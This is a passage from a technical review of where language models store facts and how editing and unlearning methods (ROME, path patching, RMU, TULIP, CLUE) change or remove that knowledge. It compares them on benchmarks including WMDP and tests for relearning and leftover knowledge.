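Only fact forcing restored some link between tracing results and editing success. With fine-tuning of five layers, layer choice explained 63.4% of the variance, and adding tracing raised this to 66.6%. Hase and colleagues attributed the link to the noisy input, because changing the target answer, or lowering its probability instead of raising it, had made little difference in the other problems. This makes sense because when noise hides the subject, the edited layers have to supply information missing from the corrupted prompt, much as the restored activations do in tracing.

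Tracing is still not a useful guide to which layer to edit. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle MLP layer would work better than choosing the layer by tracing. Fact forcing also has little practical use, since there is no need for a model to name the right country when the university's name has been scrambled.

### Newer models

Hase and colleagues tested only two models, the larger with 6 billion parameters, on short English prompts. Experiments from 2026 cover newer models, but they mostly compare layers by their average results across facts rather than for each fact.

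Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried edits at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, using a repaired version of ROME. They compared the best single layer for a whole dataset with the best layer for each fact, choosing both after seeing the edit results. On a question-answering dataset, the single layer reached 96.7% rewrite accuracy in Llama 2, against 96.9% for the best layer per fact. In Gemma 3 the figures were 97.6% and nearly 100%. The largest gap was in Gemma 3 on biographical text, where the figures were 85.4% and 93.0%. Even a method that always found the best layer for each fact would therefore usually have improved accuracy only slightly. The best single layer varied much more between models than between datasets.

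They also compared ways of choosing one layer to edit without testing every layer. Their own method uses gradients, which measure how the loss would change with each weight. It favours layers where the gradients for the old and new answers are large and aligned. The table gives overall scores on the question-answering dataset, combining success on the edited prompt, paraphrases, unrelated questions and questions that need an extra reasoning step.

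| How the layer was chosen | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (mean of three layers) | 63.5 | 83.1 | 70.9 |
| By causal tracing | 69.4 | 85.5 | 75.1 |
| By gradients | 71.1 | 86.2 | 78.2 |

Tracing did better than chance in all three models, which modestly challenges the view that it doesn't help. But three random layers are a small sample, and the accuracy scores use teacher forcing, which overstates how well edits work. On Gemma 3's paraphrases, the random layers beat the traced one, 76.9% to 70.4%. Tracing seems able to identify a reasonable layer for a whole model, which is compatible with the earlier finding that it doesn't show which layer suits a particular fact.

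Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. They moved a four-layer edit through each model and compared its success with the tracing effect at the same depth. In LLaDA, the two rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33. Dream's trace was probably accurate, because its profile closely matched the one they got by setting MLP outputs to zero, which tests whether those layers are necessary. But edits to Dream also worked well outside the layers that mattered most for recall. They also chose the layers to edit in their comparison models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, by trying edits.

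*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly small benefit from tracing in a version of Gemma 3 that handles images. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time at layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% at the last three layers. The edits were made with a trained network that generates weight changes, so ROME's problem with the final layer may not apply.

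Some editing methods still use causal tracing. *Moir* (2026) uses it to choose six adjacent layers in each model, and reports that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. The peak can also move when only the prompt's wording changes. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three differently worded prompts and found peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20. These are individual examples, but such shifts could weaken a fact-by-fact correlation between tracing results and edit success even if where a fact is stored did matter for editing. They wouldn't explain why edits succeed at nearly every layer.

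### Overriding a fact from another layer

Hase and colleagues suggested an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A strong edit at one layer could then override what five or ten other layers contribute. They didn't test this explanation, and they noted that it doesn't fit easily with another finding. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it ought to matter where information enters the residual stream.

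The explanation is plausible because the final scores are sums of the layers' contributions. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 6 to the score of "Spain" relative to "Sweden", and an edit at layer 6 produces a contribution of 10 in favour of "Sweden". "Sweden" then leads by 4, which makes it e^4, or about 55, times as likely as "Spain". The model gives the new answer even though the old contribution remains.

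Later layers take as input whatever the residual stream carries, and ROME fits its new output vector with those layers in place. It can therefore find a vector that they will respond to at the depth being edited, which may resolve the difficulty about swapping layers.

If this explanation is right, an edited answer needn't develop inside the model the way the original did. In one example, Benz and colleagues converted GPT-2 XL's residual stream into token scores after each layer for the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". Before the edit, the first sign of South Africa appeared at layer 39, and "South" became the top token at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24.

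The old answer should also be recoverable, and the evidence for this is stronger. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to undo ROME edits without knowing the edited fact or the original weights. They used a singular value decomposition to split the edited matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by size. They expected the edit to dominate the largest pieces because it has to promote the new answer strongly. Deleting up to 15 of these pieces restored the model's original next token for as many as 94% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) extends the idea to models with 100 edits and reverses chosen edits about as well as editing the facts back would. Neither result shows which layer supplied the old answer, and the answer may have come partly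 from the edited matrix itself.

A prompt can sometimes bring back the answer that an edit replaced. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama 3 to give a new US president. The edited model answered "Joe Biden" again when the prompt first asked whether Joe Biden was the president. When they put a Wikipedia summary of the old answer before the prompt, the model returned to that answer in 55% of test cases for ROME and 73% for AlphaEdit. They had selected cases that showed this behaviour, so we can't infer much from these rates about how common it is. All the texts they added also mention the old answer, so the model may have partly copied it. But they also found that certain attention heads in later layers put the old answer back into the residual stream, and editing a middle MLP layer doesn't change those heads' weights.

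If editing any of several components can produce the same change, a successful edit is also weak evidence that the edited component stores what changed. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model that has 1,024 attention heads. With a simple method of altering the heads' outputs, editing 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness worked much better than editing 16 random ones. When they optimised the changes, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and about as well as fine-tuning attention layers throughout the model. Five of 24 single heads picked at random also worked that well.

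### Overriding and erasing

An edit *overrides* a fact when the new answer outweighs the old one, and *erases* it when the old answer can no longer be recovered from the model. Hase and colleagues tested only overriding. Even their "fact erasure" problem measured whether the old answer became less likely on given prompts, which an edit can achieve by suppressing that answer from elsewhere in the model. They didn't run a relearning test, so their results don't show whether any of the edits removed knowledge.

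Localization should matter more for erasing a fact than for overriding it. To override a fact, an editor needs only one place from which a strong enough signal can reach the output, and GPT-J has many. To erase it, the editor has to deal with every copy that could support the old answer, because a missed copy can undo an erasure even though it may not harm an override. Causal tracing could therefore be a poor guide to the best layer to edit, and removal could still require some form of localization. Guo and colleagues have since replied with a similar argument, that it matters which mechanism an editor localizes, although later work on unlearning found a similar gap between localization and success.

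## Editing where a fact is looked up or where it is read out

Causal tracing measures how much a component affects the final answer, but not how. Researchers who have studied recall step by step usually divide it into two stages, much as Meng and colleagues had proposed. In *lookup*, early and middle layers add facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. In *extraction*, later components carry the requested fact to the end of the prompt.

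The difference could affect whether an edit changes all of the model's answers about a fact. Suppose the lookup layers write the number +3 into an athlete's vector for basketball and −3 for baseball. Some attention heads read this number to complete sentences, and others read it to answer multiple-choice questions. If an editor reverses the sign only in the sentence-completing heads, the model will write that a basketball player plays baseball, but it will still pick basketball from a list because the number in the vector is still +3. If the editor changes the number itself to −3, both answers change.

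### Evidence for the two stages

Much of the evidence comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They ran about 1,200 CounterFact prompts through GPT-2 XL and a similar number through GPT-J, and stopped the final position from attending to other tokens for a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to receive the relation ("is owned by") before information about the subject.

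By then the subject's vector already contains many facts. When Geva and colleagues converted it into token scores, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were words from Wikipedia text about the subject. For Iron Man, they included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at the subject's position reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

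Attention heads perform most of the extraction. For 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer sent the final position an update whose top token was the model's answer. MLP layers did so for 31.3%. Before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th among the tokens in the subject's vector, so the heads select one fact from many. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) divides these heads into those that read mainly the subject, mainly the relation, or both. It finds that their contributions add up to the answer.

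The stages overlap somewhat, because some attention heads also store facts. Geva and colleagues found that 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% of those in GPT-J involved a head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer.

### Finding the lookup layers

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether edits hold up better when they change the layers where a model looks up a fact. They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and had to find the lookup layers in each.

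Guo and colleagues used *probes* to find where the models look up which sport an athlete plays. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Here, the probes predicted basketball, baseball or football from the activations after each layer. If a probe fails after layer 1 and succeeds after layer 8, the layers in between have made the sport readable. Accuracy rose steeply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two models, so the researchers took the MLP layers in those ranges as the lookup site. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected how readable the sport was, but the researchers didn't include them in the site.

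CounterFact has too many different answers for such a classifier, so for those facts they used *path patching*, which *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops as a general way to test claims about where a behaviour is located. It measures the effect of one component (the sender) on another (the receiver) along a chosen route. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a version with these steps:

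1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the altered run. Freeze the other attention heads at their original values so that the change can't travel through them, and save what the receiver now computes.
3. Run the original prompt once more with that saved value in the receiver, and measure how far the model's preference for the right answer changes.

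Guo and colleagues first used the final scores as the receiver to find the heads and MLP layers that affect the answer directly, which they treated as the extraction components. They then used those components as receivers and tested each MLP layer as a sender. As an invented example, suppose the right answer leads a wrong one by 4 points. If altering what an MLP layer sends directly to the final scores cuts the lead only to 3.9, but altering what it sends to the extraction components cuts it to 3, that layer is probably part of lookup.

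Path patching, like causal tracing, measures effects on the output, but it also shows the route by which a component produces its effect.

### Fine-tuning the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues made each edit by training only the chosen components, using ordinary gradient descent. The training raised the probability of the new answer while preserving other facts and the model's predictions on general text. They compared the lookup layers with components chosen by causal tracing, by a faster approximation called attribution patching, and at random, all with equal numbers of trainable parameters. They also tested training all MLP layers and training the whole model.

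Their sports data covered 1,567 athletes. In one task, they assigned 16 or 64 athletes the wrong sport. In another, they reassigned everyone who played a given sport to golf. They also edited 16 or 64 facts from CounterFact. On the prompt format used in training, the methods did about equally well.

The clearest difference was on multiple-choice questions. For individual athletes, the model chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often after edits to the lookup layers than after edits anywhere else. Lookup edits also carried over best to multiple-choice questions on CounterFact, and changed neighbouring facts slightly less. When the edit changed a whole sport to golf, most methods did about equally well, though lookup edits did slightly better on multiple choice.

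The goal of a separate experiment was to make the models forget which athletes play basketball, without giving them a new answer. The table shows accuracy in percent, and lower is better in the two columns about basketball players.

| Components trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
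| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

Training only the components that attribution patching selected produced a model that never named basketball on the original prompt but still chose it on 76.7% of multiple-choice questions, where guessing among four sports would score 25%. The figure was 19.6% after training the whole model and 11.0% after training only the lookup layers. On this task, training the wrong components was much worse than training the whole model, while training the lookup layers was only modestly better.

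The random components make a poor baseline here because training them barely changed the answers, even on the original prompt. Guo and colleagues found that the best learning rate depended heavily on which components they trained, but they tuned it only for the lookup components, the causal tracing components and the whole model. For the random components, they reused the rate chosen for causal tracing.

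They also tested whether the models could relearn the forgotten facts. After editing individual athletes, they retrained each model on the true sports of half of those athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. If these figures are plain accuracy, 20% is below the 33% expected from guessing among three sports, which suggests that the false answers survived the retraining. That would be evidence that the edits durably override the old facts, which is a weaker result than removing them.

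Training the whole model, all MLP layers or random components gave results that Guo and colleagues describe as "competitive" with lookup on this test. Relearning did little to distinguish the methods in the other tasks. When they had edited every athlete in a sport to play golf, the models regained 100% accuracy whichever method was used, since a model retrained on half of the basketball players can infer that the rest play basketball too. On CounterFact, no method led to more than 7% being regained. The evidence for durability therefore comes from a single task about athletes, with three possible answers.

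### A broad target

This result doesn't favour narrow bottlenecks. The extraction components serve many facts and have a large direct effect on the output, so methods that trace the output find them easily. Guo and colleagues call the lookup components "more diffuse", yet edits to them held up better. In the experiment with 16 CounterFact facts, the lookup layers had about 1.13 billion parameters, while all the extraction heads together had 27 million.

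But it isn't clear that the traced edits failed because they targeted extraction. The components that causal tracing chose for those 16 facts included 36% of the lookup parameters and 30% of the extraction parameters. Attribution patching favored extraction more clearly, choosing 9% of the lookup parameters and about 60% of the extraction parameters. In a follow-up, Guo and colleagues learned which weights to set to zero, keeping the total near 6 million. Within the components that causal tracing had chosen, this removed similar shares of the weights in the extraction MLP layers (0.15%) and the lookup layers (0.13%). They didn't train the extraction components alone, which would have been the most direct test.

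Finding the lookup layers also took manual analysis for each model and dataset, and the facts were simple links between a subject and a one-word answer. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests that such facts suit mechanistic localization. It compares unlearning biological knowledge with unlearning induction, a pattern-copying skill, and attributes localization's advantage over random choice to knowledge held mostly in MLP layers.

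Lookup can be diffuse even when a trace seems to show distinct sites. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced the masked-word model LLaDA by restoring ten adjacent layers at a time, and found one peak in layers 0 to 8 and another in layers 18 to 25. Interventions on single layers showed that the later peak was a sum of many small, redundant contributions. The early layers did have a distinct effect, but only as a block. Restoring all of layers 0 to 8 had an effect of 0.936 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.238 for restoring only the attention in layer 0 and 0.781 for restoring only the MLP layers from 1 to 8.

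### Probing for leftover knowledge

Guo and colleagues also used probes to look for the old answers after an edit. They trained the probes on athletes whose sports they had not edited, then applied them to the edited athletes. After edits guided by causal tracing, the probes still detected the old sport in early layers with almost 100% accuracy. After edits to the lookup layers, the probes detected the old sport least often, and detected the new sport earlier and more consistently than after any other edit.

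Part of this difference follows from where the edits were. An edit confined to late layers can't change the activations before them, so a probe on early layers will still find the old answer. The finding still has some value, because any later component that can read the knowledge left in early layers can use it. But the early-layer scores can't show that lookup edits removed knowledge more thoroughly from the layers they changed. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model, all MLP layers or random MLP layers gave probe results similar to those from lookup edits.

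Low probe accuracy is also weak evidence that knowledge is gone. The probes were linear classifiers with three possible answers, and a stronger probe might have found more. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used a probe that could produce whole answers, training a new output matrix on the activations after each layer. They trained it on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the rest. In one example, a model had supposedly forgotten the year of a party Elton John described. The model answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 of 32 produced the correct year, 2005.

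Reisizadeh and colleagues found such leftovers on three benchmarks, which cover fictional authors, news articles and hazardous biology. On the biology questions, a method called RMU, which shifts activations at a chosen layer, looked successful in multiple-choice tests and under linear probes, but the model still leaked substantially when the probe could generate free text. They didn't test edits to lookup layers. Those edits might do better, but the low linear-probe scores after them don't show that they do.

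They also proved that a model's activations can still contain a fact when its output reveals nothing about it. For example, suppose that moving the final vector along some direction adds 5 to every token's score. The output stays the same, because only differences between scores affect the probabilities. But a different output matrix could still recover whatever the model encodes along that direction.

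Their own unlearning method trains the model against such probes, but the model could still recover a good deal of what it had unlearned. On the news articles, its score for repeating text word for word rose from 0.9 after unlearning to 26.8 after a relearning attack. With the most resistant of the other methods they tested, the score rose from 0.0 to 39.5.

### Other routes to the same answer

Editing the lookup layers should be enough if every route to the answer depends on them. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested how many layers a model needs to retrieve a fact. On a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they passed her representation through a few chosen layers. For the layers in between, they used activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. They then searched for a set of layers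 that was enough for the model to still answer "German", but would not be enough if any layer were removed.

These sets averaged 5.9 layers in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial token vectors as a layer, and they often skipped layers in between. In Llama, lookup finished at layer 4.6 on average. When Hochman and colleagues allowed the search to finish later, it found a different working set for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative sets finished around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen.

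Lookup edits in Llama-3-8B changed only layers 2 to 8, so they could have left deeper alternatives intact. In the example with the athlete's number, if an edit writes −3 but deeper layers can add +4, the total is +1 and the model still outputs "basketball". But Hochman and colleagues didn't edit anything, and they don't know whether models normally use these deeper alternatives. They suggest that the need for several steps also explains the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found, since an edit could succeed by changing any necessary step, whether or not the fact is stored there.

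Models can also recall some facts without looking them up at the subject. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on invented facts about films and actors, then ran the original models using the fine-tuned weights only at certain tokens. Using them only at the first actor's name, or only at the last token of the prompt, was sometimes enough to recall the co-star. Using them at both places nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model, while using them everywhere except those two places gave almost no correct answers. Recall at the last token relied partly on MLP layers near the end of the model, far from the layers that Guo and colleagues edited. Facts learned in the original training may behave differently.

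Lookup may not always happen mainly in MLP layers either. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found the familiar reliance on early MLP layers in GPT and Llama models, but early attention layers mattered more in Qwen models. The effect was small when they corrupted those attention layers and became clear only when they set the layers' outputs to zero. Even so, editing a Qwen model by training only its MLP layers might miss much of the lookup.

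Extraction heads can also supply the old answer. Xie and colleagues, for example, found that later heads restored it in edited models. Throughout the early layers of those models, the old answer ranked below the new one in the subject's vector, so the edit had changed lookup roughly as intended. Similar heads restored the old answer in models that had supposedly unlearned a fact. These results fit the finding that some heads store facts in their own weights.

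Erasing a fact might therefore require changing some extraction heads as well as the lookup layers. But those heads are also used to extract many other facts. *TULIP* (2026), an unlearning method that chooses a layer for each input, avoids changing the layers that read out answers to preserve the model's general ability.

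## Unlearning at one layer or at several

Developers who worry about misuse often want to remove a whole subject from a model, such as the virology needed to build a weapon. They can't list every fact in such a subject, let alone trace each one. *RMU* (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) trains the model so that text about the subject produces useless activations at one chosen layer, which doesn't require finding the individual facts.

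### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the unlearning method RMU and a test of hazardous knowledge. RMU requires a forget set (for biology, research papers), a retain set (ordinary Wikipedia text) and a frozen copy of the original model.

1. Choose a layer, and draw a random vector u of length 1 that stays the same throughout training.
2. Run forget text through the model. At each token, measure the squared distance between the vector at the chosen layer and c·u, where the number c sets how long the target vector is.
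3. Run retain text through both the model and its frozen copy, and measure the squared distance between their vectors at that layer.
4. Adjust the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce both distances, and repeat.

With h(t) for the model's vector at token t and h₀(t) for the frozen copy's, the quantities are:

forget loss = average over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

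total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

For example, let u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 5, so the target is (3, 4). The vector for a token of hazardous text starts at (1, 0), which gives a forget loss of 4 + 16 = 20. Training moves it to (2, 3), where the forget loss is 2. Suppose this also shifts the vector for a token of ordinary text by 0.1 in each coordinate, a squared distance of 0.02. With α = 100, that shift adds 2 to the loss, so the total falls from 20 to 4. The hazardous token's vector is now 3.6 times its original length. Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that later layers have trouble processing vectors that are too long, which would explain why the model can no longer answer.

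RMU relies on a bottleneck that every transformer has, the residual stream, which carries everything that earlier layers pass to later ones. RMU can therefore disrupt recall even if we don't know which layers store the facts. But it changes the weights in only three layers, so whatever the other layers store remains in the model.

RMU applies its loss at one layer, but developers can choose separately which weights to change, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) does. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) uses a typical setup, applying the loss at layer 7 and updating only the second MLP matrix in layers 5, 6 and 7.

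### How well the removal works and lasts

The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. In 2024, Li and colleagues reported that RMU greatly lowered scores on biosecurity and cybersecurity while mostly preserving general knowledge and conversational ability. They left the chemistry knowledge in because they were unsure that the benefit of removing it would justify the damage to general ability. Neither linear probes nor adversarial prompts recovered the removed knowledge, but Reisizadeh and colleagues later found some of it with stronger probes.

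Later results for RMU are less impressive. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, ran RMU on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and scored each result by multiplying forgetting by retained general knowledge. RMU raised the score from 0.28 to 0.40 in Mistral, but only from 0.27 to 0.28 in Olmo 3, and not at all in Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5. The best value of α varied a great deal between models, so some of these failures may come from poor tuning. Stronger methods now exist, including one in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) that gets lower WMDP scores than RMU on two models, with slightly better general knowledge.

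The removal also tends not to survive fine-tuning. In several studies cited by Atil and colleagues, targeted retraining often brought the knowledge back. This isn't surprising for RMU, since retraining only has to undo a shift in the activations, not teach the subject again.

### How many layers toxicity needs

Atil and colleagues also tried an RMU-like loss on toxic language, and it reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%. They then designed a method that acts at several layers. At each chosen layer, they trained a linear probe to tell toxic text from other text, which gives a direction d for that layer. Their forget loss is

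sum over chosen layers of (h·d)²

where h is the layer's vector at the last token of a toxic text. The loss is zero when the vector has no component along the toxic direction at any of those layers.

The directions differed considerably from layer to layer. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, especially in the early layers, so removing one layer's direction from the stream removes little of another's. Later layers can also reintroduce toxicity after an earlier layer has suppressed it. The main version of the method updates nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model, and reduced toxicity by 6% to 24%.

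To see how many layers were needed, they updated different groups of one to nine layers in Llama-3.1-8B. Updating one or two layers left toxicity close to the original model's. Groups of three or more did better on average, though adding more layers didn't always help. Which layers they updated mattered nearly as much as how many, and the best groups usually included middle and later layers. Some of these groups cut toxicity substantially with little loss of general knowledge.

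Each extra layer adds trainable weights and another loss term, so some of the gain may come from stronger training rather than from covering more depth. Differences between groups with the same number of layers are better evidence that location matters. But Atil and colleagues didn't run a relearning test, so updating more layers may have suppressed toxicity more thoroughly without removing it.

### Choosing a layer for each answer

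Toxicity is a broad tendency, so removing it may require changing more layers than removing a single fact. Even for facts, the right layer to change may differ from fact to fact. *TULIP*, published in September 2026, tests this with invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on questions about 200 of these authors and another copy, the "oracle", on the same data without 5% of the authors. The oracle is the model that perfect unlearning of those authors would produce.

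They ran the oracle on a question about a missing author and replaced its vector at the final position, after one layer, with the vector from the fully trained model. The oracle's own later layers then finished the computation. Without the replacement, the oracle predicted 61% of the answer tokens, presumably because many are easy to guess from the question and the answer so far. With the replacement, it predicted all of them.

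Copying the vector from the last layer would succeed almost trivially, so the informative result is how early the replacement starts to work. The researchers define a boundary for each token as the earliest layer where the replacement succeeds and continues to succeed at every later layer. In their terms, the model *forms* the answer before the boundary and *reads it out* afterwards. Formation includes both lookup and extraction, because the answer has to reach the final position before the replacement can transfer it. The boundary varied widely between tokens.

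Developers have no oracle in practice, so TULIP estimates the boundary with the *logit lens*, which converts the residual stream into token scores after each layer. The estimated boundary is the earliest layer from which the right token keeps the highest score through the final layer. If the right token ranks first after layer 18, drops at layer 19 and ranks first again from layer 22 onward, the boundary is layer 22. The forget loss is the squared cosine between the vector at that layer and the right token's row of the output matrix, so minimizing it makes the two closer to perpendicular. A retain loss penalizes changes to the vectors for other text at every layer.

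The table shows accuracy in percent on Zephyr-7B, a 32-layer model, after the researchers removed biosecurity or cybersecurity knowledge. MMLU measures general knowledge. LUNAR, another single-layer method, redirects activations towards those of a refusal. SimNPO lowers the probability of the text to be forgotten without choosing a layer.

| Method | Biosecurity questions | MMLU afterwards | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU afterwards |
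|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.7 | 58.9 | 42.7 | 58.8 |
| RMU | 45.2 | 51.2 | 34.9 | 57.8 |
| LUNAR | 55.3 | 52.7 | 40.8 | 57.5 |
| SimNPO | 46.0 | 50.5 | 26.8 | 56.3 |
| TULIP | 37.0 | 52.8 | 26.7 | 58.5 |

TULIP did best overall, although its biosecurity score was still 12 points above guessing. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to RMU, because the retain texts were close in subject to the forget texts, and Li and colleagues had found that RMU works better when the two are clearly different. The reported search for RMU's layer also covered only layers 20 to 25.

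Other experiments isolate the choice of layer better. Applying TULIP's loss at the same layer for every answer, even the best such layer, worked worse than choosing a layer for each answer. Moving the loss to a layer before or after each estimated boundary also gave worse results. Using the estimated boundaries to place RMU's own loss raised its forgetting score on the invented authors from 0.09 to 0.39 and barely changed its score on other material. The forgetting score is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference from the oracle, so higher is better, but it isn't a percentage of facts forgotten. All of these comparisons used a single training run.

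If no layer suits every answer, a developer who applies the unlearning loss at a single layer has to compromise. Suppose the model finishes forming one answer at layer 12 and another at layer 24. A loss at layer 12 doesn't train layers 13 to 24, so they can still form the second answer. Moving the loss to layer 24 lets it affect both answers, but it then also trains layers 13 to 24, which read out the first answer and many others that the model should keep.

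TULIP updates many layers, because the gradient from its loss reaches every layer up to the boundary. For the answer that forms at layer 24, it updates 24 layers, whereas RMU updates three. But the intended change is narrow, the removal of a single direction, and this may be a weakness. Forgetting persisted when the researchers reworded the questions or stored the weights with 8 bits each. At 4 bits, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.30, and they suggest that a change to one direction is too localized to survive such coarse rounding. They didn't test relearning.

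### The case for narrower updates

The best argument for restricting an update is that it spares other abilities. In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to spare them by identifying which neurons serve the forget set, the retain set or both. They first find a circuit for each set and label whether each part needs all of its inputs or any one of them. They then write the two circuits as a logical formula that requires the forget circuit to fail and the retain circuit to work, and use a program to look for a consistent solution.

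For example, suppose a model can produce a hazardous answer using either neuron A or neuron B, but needs both B and C for a task that should be kept. Removing the answer requires changing both A and B, while preserving the task requires keeping B and C. A is therefore safe to change, but B is a "conflict neuron". CLUE trains neurons like A only for forgetting, and neurons like B for both forgetting and retention.

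Methods that updated only part of the model preserved more of its other abilities. In one test of unlearning biosecurity knowledge, with a pronoun-resolution task as the retain set, average accuracy on unrelated tasks fell from 62.4% to 49.9% with CLUE and to 38.5% with the best method that trained the whole model. Forgetting was about equal, with accuracy on the biosecurity questions at 38.3% for CLUE and 39.5% for the other method. CLUE also scored far higher on the retain task, although the model had trained on that task and ended up better at it than before unlearning.

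Still, a loss of 12.5 points is large, and it was CLUE's smallest loss across the eight WMDP tests. The update was also broad. CLUE changed 56% of the parameters in this test, while RMU typically changes 3 of the 224 weight matrices in the same model. Forgetting also improved when Chen and colleagues used denser circuits, which include more of the model.

Chen and colleagues' neuron counts suggest why a narrow edit is hard to make. With cybersecurity as the forget set and a sentiment task as the retain set, only about 4% of neurons were safe to change, while 44% were in conflict. The two subjects have little in common, so much of the overlap is probably general language processing. Finding the neurons more precisely wouldn't remove this entanglement. The researchers ran no relearning test, so CLUE's results are evidence about collateral damage, but not about whether the unlearning lasts.

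Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case in *Where Identity Lives*. They took models that handle both images and text and fine-tuned them on invented profiles linking faces to personal facts. They then tried to make a model forget some of these people without using any data about the others. With no retain set to protect the rest of the model, the choice of weights to update should matter more than usual.

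They used three tests to choose the weights. The first, causal tracing, swapped the photo for another person's to show where the model uses a person's identity. The second copied weights from the fine-tuned model into the original one to show where the fine-tuned model stores that information. Copying only the MLP weights restored about 80% of what copying both MLP and attention weights restored, and copying only the attention weights restored 58%. The third checked for entanglement by comparing the weights that matter for personal facts with those that matter for visible details such as hair colour. All three tests pointed to the language model's MLP layers, mostly those in its early and middle part.

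The table compares different targets in Qwen2.5-VL, which has 28 layers. Each group of MLP layers contains seven layers. The figures are percentages of answers that contained a true fact.

| Weights updated | People to forget | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Whole language model | 60.0 | 73.5 |
| MLP layers with the largest tracing effects | 50.0 | 76.8 |
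| MLP layers with middling effects | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| MLP layers with the smallest effects | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| Random MLP layers | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention layers around the tracing peak | 74.0 | 76.5 |

Updating the layers with the largest effects worked better than updating the whole model on both measures. Updating random layers or those with the smallest effects broke the model. Ko and colleagues then added a loss that preserves answers about clothing, background and other visible details, which lowered the score to 36.0 for the people to be forgotten while leaving it at 74.9 for others. They also varied the number of layers updated with this loss. Three were too few, leaving the score for the people to be forgotten at 62.0. Nine did no better than seven, and 14 did slightly worse.

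This is one of the few results here with a relearning test. Ko and colleagues retrained each unlearned model on 10% to 30% of the forgotten people and tested it on the rest. The profiles are invented, so learning about one person does little to help a model guess facts about another. True answers about the remaining people rose by 2.3 points on average with their method, compared with 8.7 for a similar forget loss applied throughout the language model and 19.7 for plain gradient ascent. The increases were 4.3 and 4.7 points for two methods that used a retain set. Each method was run only once, so these last two differences are too small to be much evidence that Ko and colleagues' method is better.

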